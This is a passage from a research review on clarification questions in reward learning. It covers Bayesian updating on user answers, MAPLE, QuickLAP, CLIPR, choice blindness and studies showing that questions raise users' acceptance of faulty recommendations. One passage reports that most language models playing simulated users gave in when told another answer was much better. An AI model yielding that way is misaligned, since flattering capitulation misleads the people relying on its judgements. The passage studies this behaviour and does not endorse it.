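For reward feedback, the same person's next few labels could replace the known correct answer. Training would reward a question if the person's reply helped a fixed reward model predict those labels. Some of the labels could be wrong, so training would need several for each question to avoid penalising a good question because of one mistaken label.

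### How well current models ask

Dutta and colleagues measured the questions models ask and the mistakes they make by not asking. They used ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. For each request, a simulated user has a short list of preferences that identify one intended meaning. The user reveals a preference only if the model asks about it or gets it wrong. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgement.

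Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered straight away. On the factual questions, they made 0.81 and 0.88 wrong assumptions per conversation, and only 32% and 31% of conversations were free of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant ones. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations without these faults |
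|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Prompt revised after reviewing mistakes | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The simple instruction to ask questions prevented most wrong assumptions but led to many repeated questions. Conversations more than doubled in length, and final accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. The same instruction raised the share of conversations without faults from 19.9% to 29.6% for charts but lowered it from 36.0% to 17.4% for database queries.

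The researchers improved the prompt by having a coding assistant review 600 conversations, identify recurring mistakes and add instructions to prevent them. The revised prompt gave the highest share of conversations without faults on all three tasks. The reviewed conversations came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Designers could use this approach for reward feedback by saving clarification questions and their answers, then revising the prompt to prevent recurring faults.

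Smaller open-weight models also tend not to ask. Sikes and Sreedharan found that none of the models they tested asked a question without being told to, even though the prompt directly asked them to identify the person's goals. When the models were told to ask, the answers, which came from another language model playing the person, helped them identify goals much better in some types of problem, but not all. This task is closer to reward feedback than the factual questions are, because the models had to infer a person's goals from the behaviour that person expected.

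A benchmark for reward feedback would need to define irrelevant questions differently. Dutta and colleagues count a question as irrelevant if it isn't about anything on the simulated user's list. When a label is unclear, the most useful question may be about something nobody listed, such as whether the report summary included the figures.

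## Turning the answer into evidence about the reward

After the user replies, the software must work out how much the reply should change the reward function. This is simple arithmetic when the answer is "yes" or "no" and the hypotheses are already listed. In the summary example, if answers are right 90% of the time, a "yes" to the context question raises the probability of "short for emails, long for reports" (H3) from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers "always short" (H1) and "always long" (H2) from 0.25 to 0.05 each.

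Most answers take more work, because people reply in sentences and a sentence can affect different parts of the calculation.

### What an answer can change

| What changes | Example answer | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The label | "No, I meant to pick the short one for the report" | Keep the label, and multiply by the chance of this answer under each hypothesis |
| Its reliability | "I barely looked at the report summaries" | Lower the assumed reliability of that label |
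| The weights | "I'd read up to 200 extra words to get the figures" | Add a tie between a summary without the figures and one 200 words longer with them |
| The context | "Yes, it depends on what the summary is for" | Raise the probability of H3 |
| The list of features | "Only the long one had the figures" | Add a feature, then score the old labels again |

When someone withdraws a label, the calculation should include both the original choice and the later answer, because the choice is still evidence even though the two point in opposite directions. For the report, this gives H1 a probability of 0.75. If the software instead replaces "long" with "short" and gives the new label a reliability of 0.9, the probability of H1 comes out too high, at 0.92.

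An answer about reliability changes how much a choice counts as evidence, without telling us which summary the user prefers. If the user says they barely looked at the report summaries, the designer might lower the reliability of that choice from 0.8 to 0.6. H1 then becomes the most likely hypothesis, at 0.47, because that choice was the main evidence against it.

An answer that introduces a new feature requires the most work. If the user mentions the figures, the software needs at least one new hypothesis, such as "short, but the figures matter more" (H4). It must then score the old labels under H4, which it can do only if it stored the summaries as well as the choices. Suppose H4 gets a prior of 0.1 and the other priors shrink in proportion. H4 explains both choices as well as H3 does. If the remark about figures is nine times as likely under H4 as under the other hypotheses, H4's posterior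 probability is 0.71.

The feature-editing method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses language only for this last kind of change and learns the weights from demonstrations. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the method ignores what "even further" implies about the weight. It also relies on a language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. In simulated sequences of five corrections, a method that could only add features got worse over time, partly because it accumulated irrelevant ones. A system that adds features after each answer therefore needs a way to remove them.

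### Counting the same evidence twice

The prior for H4 should be the one the designer would have chosen before the user replied. After hearing about the figures, a designer can easily find H4 so plausible that they give it a prior of 0.5. But the answer is the only reason for that high prior, so multiplying by the chance of the answer counts the answer twice, and H4 reaches 0.96 instead of 0.71.

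Clarification questions make double counting likely, because the answer concerns labels that the software has already used. The full form of Bayes' rule is:

P(reward | labels, answer) ∝ P(reward) × P(labels | reward) × P(answer | reward, labels)

The calculation that gave H3 a probability of 0.9 simplified the last term to P(answer | reward), which assumes that a user's answer depends on their preferences but not on their earlier choices. That is doubtful when the question reminds them of those choices. Someone who always wants short summaries, but picked the long one by mistake, may see the two choices side by side and agree that length must depend on purpose. If 40% of users with a fixed preference say "yes" in this situation, instead of 10%, the answer raises the probability of H3 only to 0.69. If 90% of them do, the answer provides no information.

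The same mistake can happen when a language model supplies the probabilities. Suppose the designer gives the model both labels and the answer, and the model returns probabilities of 0.9 for H3 and 0.05 for each of the others. These probabilities already reflect the labels. If the software multiplies them by the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the same labels, it counts the labels twice, and H3 rises to 0.97.

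The difference between 0.9 and 0.97 affects how well the system can recover from an error. If the user then picks the short summary of another report, H3 falls from 0.9 to 0.78, which might be low enough to prompt another question. Starting from 0.97, it falls only to 0.94.

*QuickLAP* limits this problem in a system where someone steers a car and speaks at the same time. Its formula includes the steering in the term for the words, as the full version of Bayes' rule requires. The language model's marks for relevant features affect only how freely each weight can move. For each feature, the update works out as a weighted average:

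change in weight = g × (change implied by the steering) + (1 − g) × (change implied by the words)

The steering estimate's weight in the average, g, gets smaller as the language model becomes more confident in its reading of the words. If the steering implies an increase of 0.6 and the words imply 1.0, the average is 0.92 when g is 0.2 and 0.68 when g is 0.8. The two estimates overlap because the language model is shown the effect of the steering before it interprets the words. Adding them would give 1.6 and count the overlap twice, whereas the average can't exceed the larger estimate.

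In a study with 15 non-experts, combining steering and words gave a significantly lower error in the learned weights than either did alone. In simulations, words alone had worked about as well as the combination, because the scripted remarks usually referred to the relevant feature. Real participants were less direct and gave instructions such as "move to the right lane". One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, and the weighting prevented an incorrect change in the reward. Participants were trying to reproduce driving the researchers had shown them. They also spoke without being asked a question, so the study tested the update but not clarification.

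### How MAPLE combines words with choices

MAPLE, the system by Mahmud and colleagues, can use any remark about its listed concepts. In its route-planning version, the reward is a weighted sum of ten concepts, including time, safety and scenery. The process has five steps:

1. **Propose weights.** The user describes what they want, and a language model suggests a set of weights. The software repeats the request with some randomness in the output, which produces a collection of suggestions.
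2. **Turn the suggestions into probabilities.** A candidate set of weights is more probable the closer it lies, on average, to the suggestions.
3. **Choose a comparison.** The software looks for two routes between which the likely weights disagree, then has a language model check whether the user could answer.
4. **Collect the reply.** The user picks a route. They can also explain the choice, or say that the comparison was too hard.
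5. **Update.** The software multiplies the probability from the words by the Bradley–Terry probability of all the choices so far, then returns to step 3.

The second step uses the formula:

P(weights | words) ∝ exp(−b × average distance to the suggestions)

The designer sets b, which controls how much the words count. Suppose there are only two concepts, and the language model suggests weights for safety and speed of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3). With b = 5, the weights (0.8, 0.2) start out about 43 times as probable as (0.2, 0.8). The user then picks a route that is one unit faster but one unit less safe than the alternative. With a rationality coefficient of 5, this choice is about 20 times as likely under (0.2, 0.8), so (0.8, 0.2) is now only about twice as probable. A second such choice makes (0.2, 0.8) about nine times as probable as (0.8, 0.2). The user's choices can therefore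 correct a wrong interpretation of the words if b isn't too high.

With ten concepts, there are too many possible sets of weights to score them all, so MAPLE samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts from one set and repeatedly proposes changes. It tends to accept changes that raise the combined probability and sometimes accepts others. The sets it visits form a sample in which more probable sets appear more often.

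Mahmud and colleagues also tried having the language model give a range for each weight. Every value within the range was equally probable, and every value outside it had a probability of zero. This did worse in both of their test environments. Another weakness is that if the true weight is outside the range, no number of choices can raise its probability above zero.

MAPLE treats a person's words and choices as independent once the weights are known. This assumption can overstate confidence when someone picks a route and explains why. The tests probably could not have revealed the problem, because the simulated users' remarks came from their true preferences or from facts about their car.

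### What MAPLE's tests found

Mahmud and colleagues compared MAPLE with B-REX, a method that learns from choices alone. After five choices between routes, the B-REX reward predicted 79% of new choices correctly, while MAPLE with GPT-4o predicted 88%. The extra cost of the resulting routes, judged by the user's true preferences, was 0.66 with B-REX and 0.22 with MAPLE. The accuracy gap narrowed with more choices, so the language helped most when there were few.

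These results provide little evidence about clarification questions. The users were simulated, and MAPLE received an opening description of their preferences that B-REX did not. After each choice, the simulated user had a 20% chance of volunteering whether the car was petrol, electric or self-driving. Most of MAPLE's advantage therefore probably came from the opening description. Consistent with this, the relative sizes of MAPLE's weights hardly changed as more choices arrived.

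The second environment, HomeGrid, simulated a household robot that had to avoid things such as bumping into furniture or leaving plates on the floor. Here the results depended heavily on the language model:

| Method | Choices predicted correctly | Extra cost of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| B-REX (choices only) | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 87% | 0.89 |
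| MAPLE with Mistral-Large-2 | 85% | 0.55 |

GPT-4o-mini inferred badly wrong weights from some descriptions. The robot then behaved much worse than if it had ignored the words, even though the reward predicted choices about as well as before. Checking only the reward's predictive accuracy would therefore have missed the problem. These tests used models from 2024, and current ones may make this mistake less often, but it is still a good reason to examine the resulting behaviour.

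Checking whether users could answer a comparison had a clearer but limited benefit. In route planning, the simulated user could not answer if the two routes were too similar in the concepts that mattered most to that user. The user could answer about 64% of all possible comparisons, but only 43% of those MAPLE picked for being informative. Having Gemini 1.5 Pro check the comparisons raised this to 58%, still lower than if MAPLE had picked them at random.

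The check can also make things worse. Mahmud and colleagues prove that, with enough candidate comparisons, the check improves on random selection only if the share of answerable comparisons it accepts and the share of unanswerable ones it rejects add up to more than one. This assumes that the errors don't depend on how informative a comparison is. For route planning, the rates were 0.72 and 0.62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is enough. The rates for a small Mistral model were 0.65 and 0.30, which add up to only 0.95.

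### Using a direction instead of a number

MAPLE needs a list of concepts that people can name. The method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need one because it learns how sentences relate to differences between movements. A user watches one robot movement and says how to change it, for example "move farther from the stove".

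The training data consists of pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. A neural network gives every movement a position in an abstract space, and a language model represents every sentence as a direction in that space. Training adjusts these positions and directions so that "faster" points from slow movements towards fast ones. The sentences don't express anyone's preferences, so the researchers can collect them before knowing what a particular user wants. When a user later says "faster", the system raises the probability of reward functions that would make a user likely to say this about the movement they just saw.

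In studies with people and a real robot, this method scored 23.9% higher on users' subjective ratings than learning from comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing the most informative movements to show, rather than random ones, raised the subjective ratings by a further 8.31% on average. These results are useful because they come from real users, and a sentence such as "farther from the stove" resembles a possible answer to a clarification question. But the users were commenting on a movement, not explaining an earlier choice.

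An answer that gives only a direction also leaves the amount of change unclear. If a user reads a 300-word summary and asks for a shorter one, they might want 250 words or 50. To find out, the system has to show another summary or ask about the length.

### What to infer from a feature the user leaves out

An answer can name the features that matter without saying how much each one counts. Peng and colleagues use such answers in their mushroom task, which they adapted from earlier work by Sumers and others. Besides asking which mushroom someone prefers, they ask which colour, shape and so on the person prefers. Training then minimises a combined error:

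total error = ½ × error on choices between mushrooms + ½ × error on choices between feature values

Their pragmatic version also creates labels by swapping the features a person doesn't mention. If someone doesn't mention weight, it may never matter to them, or it may just not have mattered for these two mushrooms. Peng and colleagues make the second, more cautious assumption, so they swap only the weights that appear in that pair. Even so, each mushroom has six features, and if the person mentions two, there are up to 15 ways to swap some or all of the other four. If they merely forgot to mention smell, eight of those 15 labels depend on the false assumption that smell didn't matter. All 15 labels come from one answer, so a designer who treats them as independent observations counts that answer many times.

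Peng and colleagues tested the approach with 36 people, 12 for each of three types of query. The pragmatic version learned the reward from fewer examples than plain comparisons did, especially when few features mattered. People took longer when asked about every feature than when given plain comparisons, but they did not take significantly longer with the pragmatic version. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers told participants which reward function to follow, so they knew which features mattered. People who are still working out their own preferences may leave out more.

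### Making the reward depend on context

When the answer identifies a context, the software can store it as an input to the reward model. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into finding the context and judging the options within it. They prove that the error in the predicted reward gap can't exceed the sum of two parts:

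error ≤ (error when the model has the right context) + (difference between its predictions for the right context and the inferred one)

Suppose a long summary of a report is worth 2 points more than a short one. The reward model predicts a gap of 1.5 points for reports and −2 for emails. When the document is correctly identified as a report, the error is 0.5. If the software wrongly treats it as an email, the bound on the error rises to 4, which is also the actual error in this case. A clarification question can remove the 3.5 points added by the wrong context, but it can't fix a reward model that predicts badly even with the right context.

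A reward model's scores may also depend too little on the context it is given. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends entirely on the context. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context favours an answer with nutritional facts, and another favours one about the food industry. Existing models did better with the context than without it but did not always make full use of it. After training on such examples, a model with seven billion parameters made these judgements better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Designers can run a similar check after a clarification by scoring the same short and long summaries with "for an email" and "for a report". If the user said that the purpose matters but the same summary scores higher both times, the user's answer has had too little effect.

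### Storing the answer as a rule

The answer can also become a written rule, which a language model reads each time it makes a decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system called CLIPR that does this. CLIPR first finds differences between example options that the user hasn't yet mentioned, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It then asks about these differences and turns the answers into a numbered list of rules.

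CLIPR then makes decisions in batches, and the user accepts each one or names the option they wanted. If accuracy drops well below its earlier average, a language model decides whether the rules might be at fault and asks the user a question. It may then propose a change, which CLIPR accepts only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last change. CLIPR is one of the few systems that ask a question because of unclear or unfavourable feedback and then test what they inferred from the answer against earlier feedback.

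Hyk and Saisubramanian tested the final check with a simulated user who deliberately gave misleading answers. Across three datasets, CLIPR accepted eight of the 33 changes it proposed, so the check did not stop every change that followed a misleading answer. Accuracy was still 2 to 11 percentage points higher with the check than without it.

In a study with 30 people, CLIPR chose the preferred kitchen option 84.0% of the time in situations like those used for learning. GATE, which relies on the conversation itself instead of rules, scored 69.5%, and CIPHER, which learns from users' corrections, scored 61.4%. In less familiar situations, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, but the difference was not significant. The advantage of written rules over the full conversation was clear only in the first set, which had 14 situations. The study used a fixed preference profile across all the methods,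 so it did not test what happens when preferences change.

Rules are easy for users to read, but they don't include weights or probabilities. If "keep it short" conflicts with "include the figures", the language model has to decide which matters more each time. A designer who needs a numerical reward could have a language model score behaviours against the rules, or use the rules to propose features and estimate their weights from users' choices.

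### When the language model misreads the answer

All these methods can fail if the language model misinterprets what the user said. In one conversation from the CLIPR study, the system asked whether the user liked cold drinks with a meal, and the user replied "Cold, always". The system recorded the rule "Always serve drinks cold", which left out meals. The user also asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the rule said "after lunch". Both rules are close to what the user said, yet the system could end up serving a morning coffee cold or withholding an espresso at 1 pm.

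An answer is less reliable as evidence if the language model may misread it. Suppose the user answers the context question correctly 90% of the time, and the model reverses the meaning of 5% of answers. The "yes" that the software receives is then right only 86% of the time, so H3 should rise to 0.86. If the model reverses 20% of answers, the "yes" is right only 74% of the time, and the question provides less information than another comparison of report summaries. Designers can estimate the model's error rate by testing it on answers whose meaning they already know.

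Giving the model the behaviours as well as the words can prevent some misreadings. When a participant in the QuickLAP study said "coin" instead of "cone", the language model worked out the meaning because there was a cone on the road and no coin. But context cannot prevent every misreading, so the system also needs ways to detect and undo them.

The software should store the original label and the user's exact answer, because nobody can correct its interpretation later if that is all it stores. The stored labels also allow a check like CLIPR's, in which a new rule must explain earlier choices at least as well as the old one. This check needs an exception for labels that the user has withdrawn. Suppose a user chose a short summary of an email and a long summary of a report, then explains that they always want short summaries and chose the long one by mistake. The correct rule matches only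 one of the two choices, whereas "short for emails, long for reports" matches both, so the check would reject the correct rule without the exception.

**The model should show the person the rule it inferred.** It might write, "I'll use short summaries for emails and long ones for reports. Is that right?" This is most useful when the rule includes its scope, because the errors in the CLIPR examples came from changing when a preference applied. In that study, 96.7% of participants agreed that the learned rules represented their preferences accurately. The rules still led to the wrong option in about one in six of the familiar situations, so approval of a rule doesn't guarantee good decisions.

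The software can test the rule on a new case, ideally one where the likely misreading would lead to a different choice. If the model may have applied a preference about reports to every long document, it could show the user two summaries of a contract. A choice that fits the intended rule but not the misreading is stronger evidence than the user's agreement with a written statement of the rule. One unexpected choice could be a slip, so the software should lower the rule's probability and perhaps ask again before discarding it.

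## How being asked changes what people say and accept

A clarification question can mislead even if the software interprets the answer perfectly. A user who says "I chose the long summary because it included the figures" may be guessing at the reason, or may have begun to care about the figures only after the question mentioned them. Answering a question can also change how people judge what the system does next.

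### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), is the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one experiment, which Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences they thought they saw.

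This result is a pattern across a group, so it can't show which individuals were wrong about their reasons. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, because it was very widely cited but no experimental programme was continuing the work.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individuals' explanations of their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% including those reported afterwards. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones,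 and some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The main objection is that people may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. But Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found strong signs of it among 41 people choosing between photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants picked out more than four in five of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. Nine of the ten people who never reported a swap said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

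Grassi and colleagues ran their experiment on a computer and gave people five seconds to look at each swapped picture, so their result does not prove that the 2005 participants also noticed the swaps. Detection also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

Silent detection is little better than choice blindness for a designer who wants true reasons. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had rejected. Those reasons did not explain their choices, whether the participants were fooled or just going along with the experiment.

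### Choice blindness in AI feedback

Wu repeated the experiment with ordinary reward feedback. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, the page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said the person had selected it, and asked for a reason. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. The reasons they wrote were more mixed than that figure suggests:

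| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A reason that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the answer they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Something vague, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |
| That the page showed the wrong answer | 9.0% |

Only about a fifth of the responses clearly defended the wrong answer, and more than a third still described the right one. The page showed just one answer, without a label, so people had to rely on memory. Wu acknowledges that professional labelling tools often keep both answers visible. Language models sorted the written reasons, though Wu had the classifications checked manually.

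A clarification question often begins by restating the user's choice, as in "You picked the long summary for the report." If the restatement is wrong, some users will explain a choice they never made. The error could even affect their preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites studies in which people came to like the option swapped in for their choice more within seconds. Showing both summaries with the user's choice marked should prevent much of this, and it takes only some screen space and a little reading.

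Simulated users have a different weakness in that they can be too easy to persuade. When Wu told fifteen language models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected, nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu quoted their choice correctly and said the other answer was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may be harder to persuade. Still, a simulated user that gives in this easily is a poor substitute for a person when a designer wants to know how strongly a question leads.

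### Preferences that form during the question

People sometimes have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

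These counts don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also inferred the causes from the content, and careless clicking could produce the same ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. If they are right about the causes, ratings from people with no preference carry no information about the reward and need different treatment from ratings based on preferences formed on the spot, which reflect what mattered to the person at that moment.

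A language model's suggestions can influence preferences as they form. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people design a feed for the social network Bluesky. Everyone first described the posts they wanted. Half then answered questions from GPT-5, and the rest wrote a new description using brief written guidance. The questions worked better than the guidance. Of the people who answered them, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the feed from their first description. With written guidance, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the first.

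Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. The researchers concluded that suggestions shape preferences as well as helping people express them. People also answered questions they didn't feel strongly about, and the system could then give those answers too much weight. To limit this, participants marked each answer as "mildly preferred", "preferred" or "essential", but some feeds still became too narrow. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after the interview than before.

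The interview also seemed to raise people's standards. Participants who had not taken it had 1.36 times the odds of giving a higher rating to posts from their first description. The researchers suggest that the interview made people think harder about what they wanted. But participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. The study lasted only one session, so it can't show whether the new preferences persisted.

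### How two questions affected checking

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured what people do after answering a clarification question. Their 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or finding an apartment. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Every recommendation covered three smaller decisions, each with a stated requirement. One of the three recommendations met all its requirements, and the other two each broke one.

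The brief for the smart lock required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves. The faulty recommendation then matched that preference but had a two-week delivery time. Participants could find the fault by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which stayed on the screen.

| Measure | Not asked | Asked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
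| Time spent reviewing | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | −0.54 SD |
| Time spent on the evaluation page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | −0.42 SD |
| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% | +0.38 SD |
| Accepted unchanged, correct ones | 61% | 76% | +15 points |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty ones | 39% | 52% | +13 points |
| Confidence in using it unchanged (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | +0.32 SD |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | +0.26 SD |
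| Felt that the assistant understood them (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | +0.37 SD |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | −0.41 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation, and the last four effect sizes are calculated from the study's rounded averages. All the differences in the table are statistically significant but small to moderate. People who had answered questions also named the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Their ratings of the recommendations' usefulness (5.6 versus 5.4) and their trust in the assistant did not rise significantly.

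The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, correct or faulty, without making them worse at telling the two apart. Among people who answered no questions, acceptance was 22 points higher for correct recommendations than for faulty ones. Among those who answered questions, the difference was 24 points.

Participants were more likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault concerned a decision the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. They also named the fault less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about part of a task makes that part feel settled.

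People may also have accepted more recommendations after being asked because the recommendations were better. The assistant followed the preferences people stated in their answers, but chose options at random when it had not asked. Some of the extra acceptance was therefore deserved, and requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% of recommendations. This could also explain part of the rise in acceptance of faulty recommendations, since people had fewer other reasons to reject them. Acceptance of the faulty paragraph itself rose from 57% to 66%, which was not statistically significant. An experiment could separate the explanations by asking both groups the same questions but following only one group's answers. The participants also didn't have to live with the decisions, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

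### What this could do to reward data

Zheng and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the effect on reward data is an inference. Suppose a developer treats each acceptance as positive reward feedback and the rates from the study carry over. If an assistant answers directly and 20% of its replies are faulty, people would accept 57% of its replies. If an assistant asks questions first and 40% of its replies are faulty, they would accept 66%. The developer would reward the second assistant more, even though its replies are faulty twice as often. Ratings collected after a dialogue may therefore rise even if the assistant's behaviour does not improve.

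Comparisons are safer than single ratings if the user judges both replies after the same dialogue, because a general rise in approval then cancels out. But if one reply has a fault in a part the assistant asked about and the other has a fault elsewhere, the dialogue may raise approval of the first reply more.

A developer can't correct ratings given after a dialogue by subtracting a fixed amount. The interview in the feed study seemed to make people stricter about their original feeds, whereas the questions in Zheng and colleagues' study made people more accepting. Checking the reward model's accuracy may not reveal these shifts. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a small reward model, its accuracy on unaltered labels fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If the test labels also came from people who had just answered questions, the measured accuracy might not fall at all.

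### Safeguards and their costs

The table gives five precautions against these effects. None of the studies above tested them together on reward feedback.

| Safeguard | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral options | "Should reports and emails have the same length, or different lengths?", with the order of the options varied | The question takes longer to write and still draws attention to length |
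| Easy way to decline | A "No view on this" button as prominent as the others | Some people will use it to save effort, so the model loses real answers |
| Stated confidence | "Is this a firm preference or a slight one?" | One more response for every answer |
| Later blind repeat | The original two summaries, without the question, the answer or the earlier label | Another session, and many repeats to distinguish an effect from ordinary changes of mind |
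| Different raters for evaluation | People who took no part in the dialogue judge the new behaviour | More people to pay, and they don't know the user's tastes |

Letting people decline to answer can make a large difference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. Stated confidence is less dependable, because people in the face experiment were as confident about choices they had not made as about those they had. Still, when a user says a preference is only slight, the software can use that to give the answer less weight.

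For a blind repeat, the designer also needs a comparison group that judges the same pairs twice without a question in between, because about a third of choices may change on a retest anyway. If a question raised that share from 32% to 42%, the designer would need roughly 360 repeated comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Counting only changes towards the option the question seemed to favour would be a more sensitive test of steering.

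Discarding people whose answers change can introduce a new bias. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whatever they think. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, and nobody has shown that doing so would produce a better reward model.

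Separate raters are most useful for checking stated requirements, such as the one-week limit for the lock. The user still has to judge matters of personal taste, preferably without knowing which behaviour came from the updated reward function. Zheng and colleagues also suggest asking users to compare a recommendation with their requirements before they accept it. Earlier research found that such prompts reduce overreliance on AI, but they take effort and people like them less. The assistant could also run extra checks on the parts it asked about, which would need more computation but no more work from the user.

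### Helping people notice, or steering them

A question can help people notice what they care about by raising a consideration and leaving the answer to them, but it steers them if their answer depends on the wording. A designer can test for steering by randomly varying the wording. If 70% of users choose "factual" when the question lists it first and only 50% do when it comes second, the order decided the answer for at least one in five users, though the test can't show which ones.

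One participant in the feed study shows how hard it is to judge an individual case. This person first asked for posts about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners and didn't mention tone. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or whether some fan excitement was fine, and added that "no preference" was an acceptable answer. The participant answered "factual" and marked it "essential". The new feed left out posts that were only opinion or banter. The participant thought it had "more exact information", whereas the earlier feed "was a lot of opinions".

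This fan may have always disliked opinionated posts and forgotten to say so, or they may not have minded such posts until the question gave them a standard, which they then applied to both feeds. Both explanations are consistent with the fact that the question was fairly neutral and offered a way to decline, and that the fan gave a firm answer that matched a later judgement.

If records from before the interview show that the fan regularly skipped opinionated posts, the question probably reminded them of an existing preference. Asking again several weeks later would show whether the preference had lasted, but a lasting preference could still have come from the question. In the meantime, the system could give tone a modest weight and keep some lively posts in the feed, so that the fan's later choices can support or contradict the answer.

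## Testing whether clarification improves the inferred reward

An experiment has to compare clarification with other uses of the same time. Testing the reward function only before and after the questions isn't enough, because the person could probably have improved it too by spending the same few minutes giving more labels. People's approval of the assistant is weak evidence that the reward function is better, because answering questions can itself raise their approval.

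### Five uses of ten minutes

Suppose 250 people each compare the same 30 pairs of summaries. A fixed rule flags each person's unclear labels, for example the ones that go against what their other labels predict. The experimenter then randomly assigns people to five groups of 50, and everyone works for ten more minutes:

| Group | What people do | What it would mean if clarification did better |
|---|---|---|
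| Clarification | Answer questions about the flagged labels | |
| More labels | Compare new pairs | Answers are worth more than ordinary feedback |
| Repeated labels | Judge the flagged pairs again | The benefit goes beyond correcting slips |
| Removal | Compare new pairs, while the software deletes the flagged labels | The flagged labels held information worth recovering |
| Untargeted "why?" | Answer "Why?" about each flagged label | It matters what the question is about |

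The experimenter should randomise by person rather than by label, because one answer about emails can change how the software interprets all of that person's email labels, including those that were supposed to go without clarification.

Clarification questions could struggle to outperform repeated labeling if most of the flagged labels are accidental errors. At the 20% error rate estimated from the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, two matching choices are right 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single choice.

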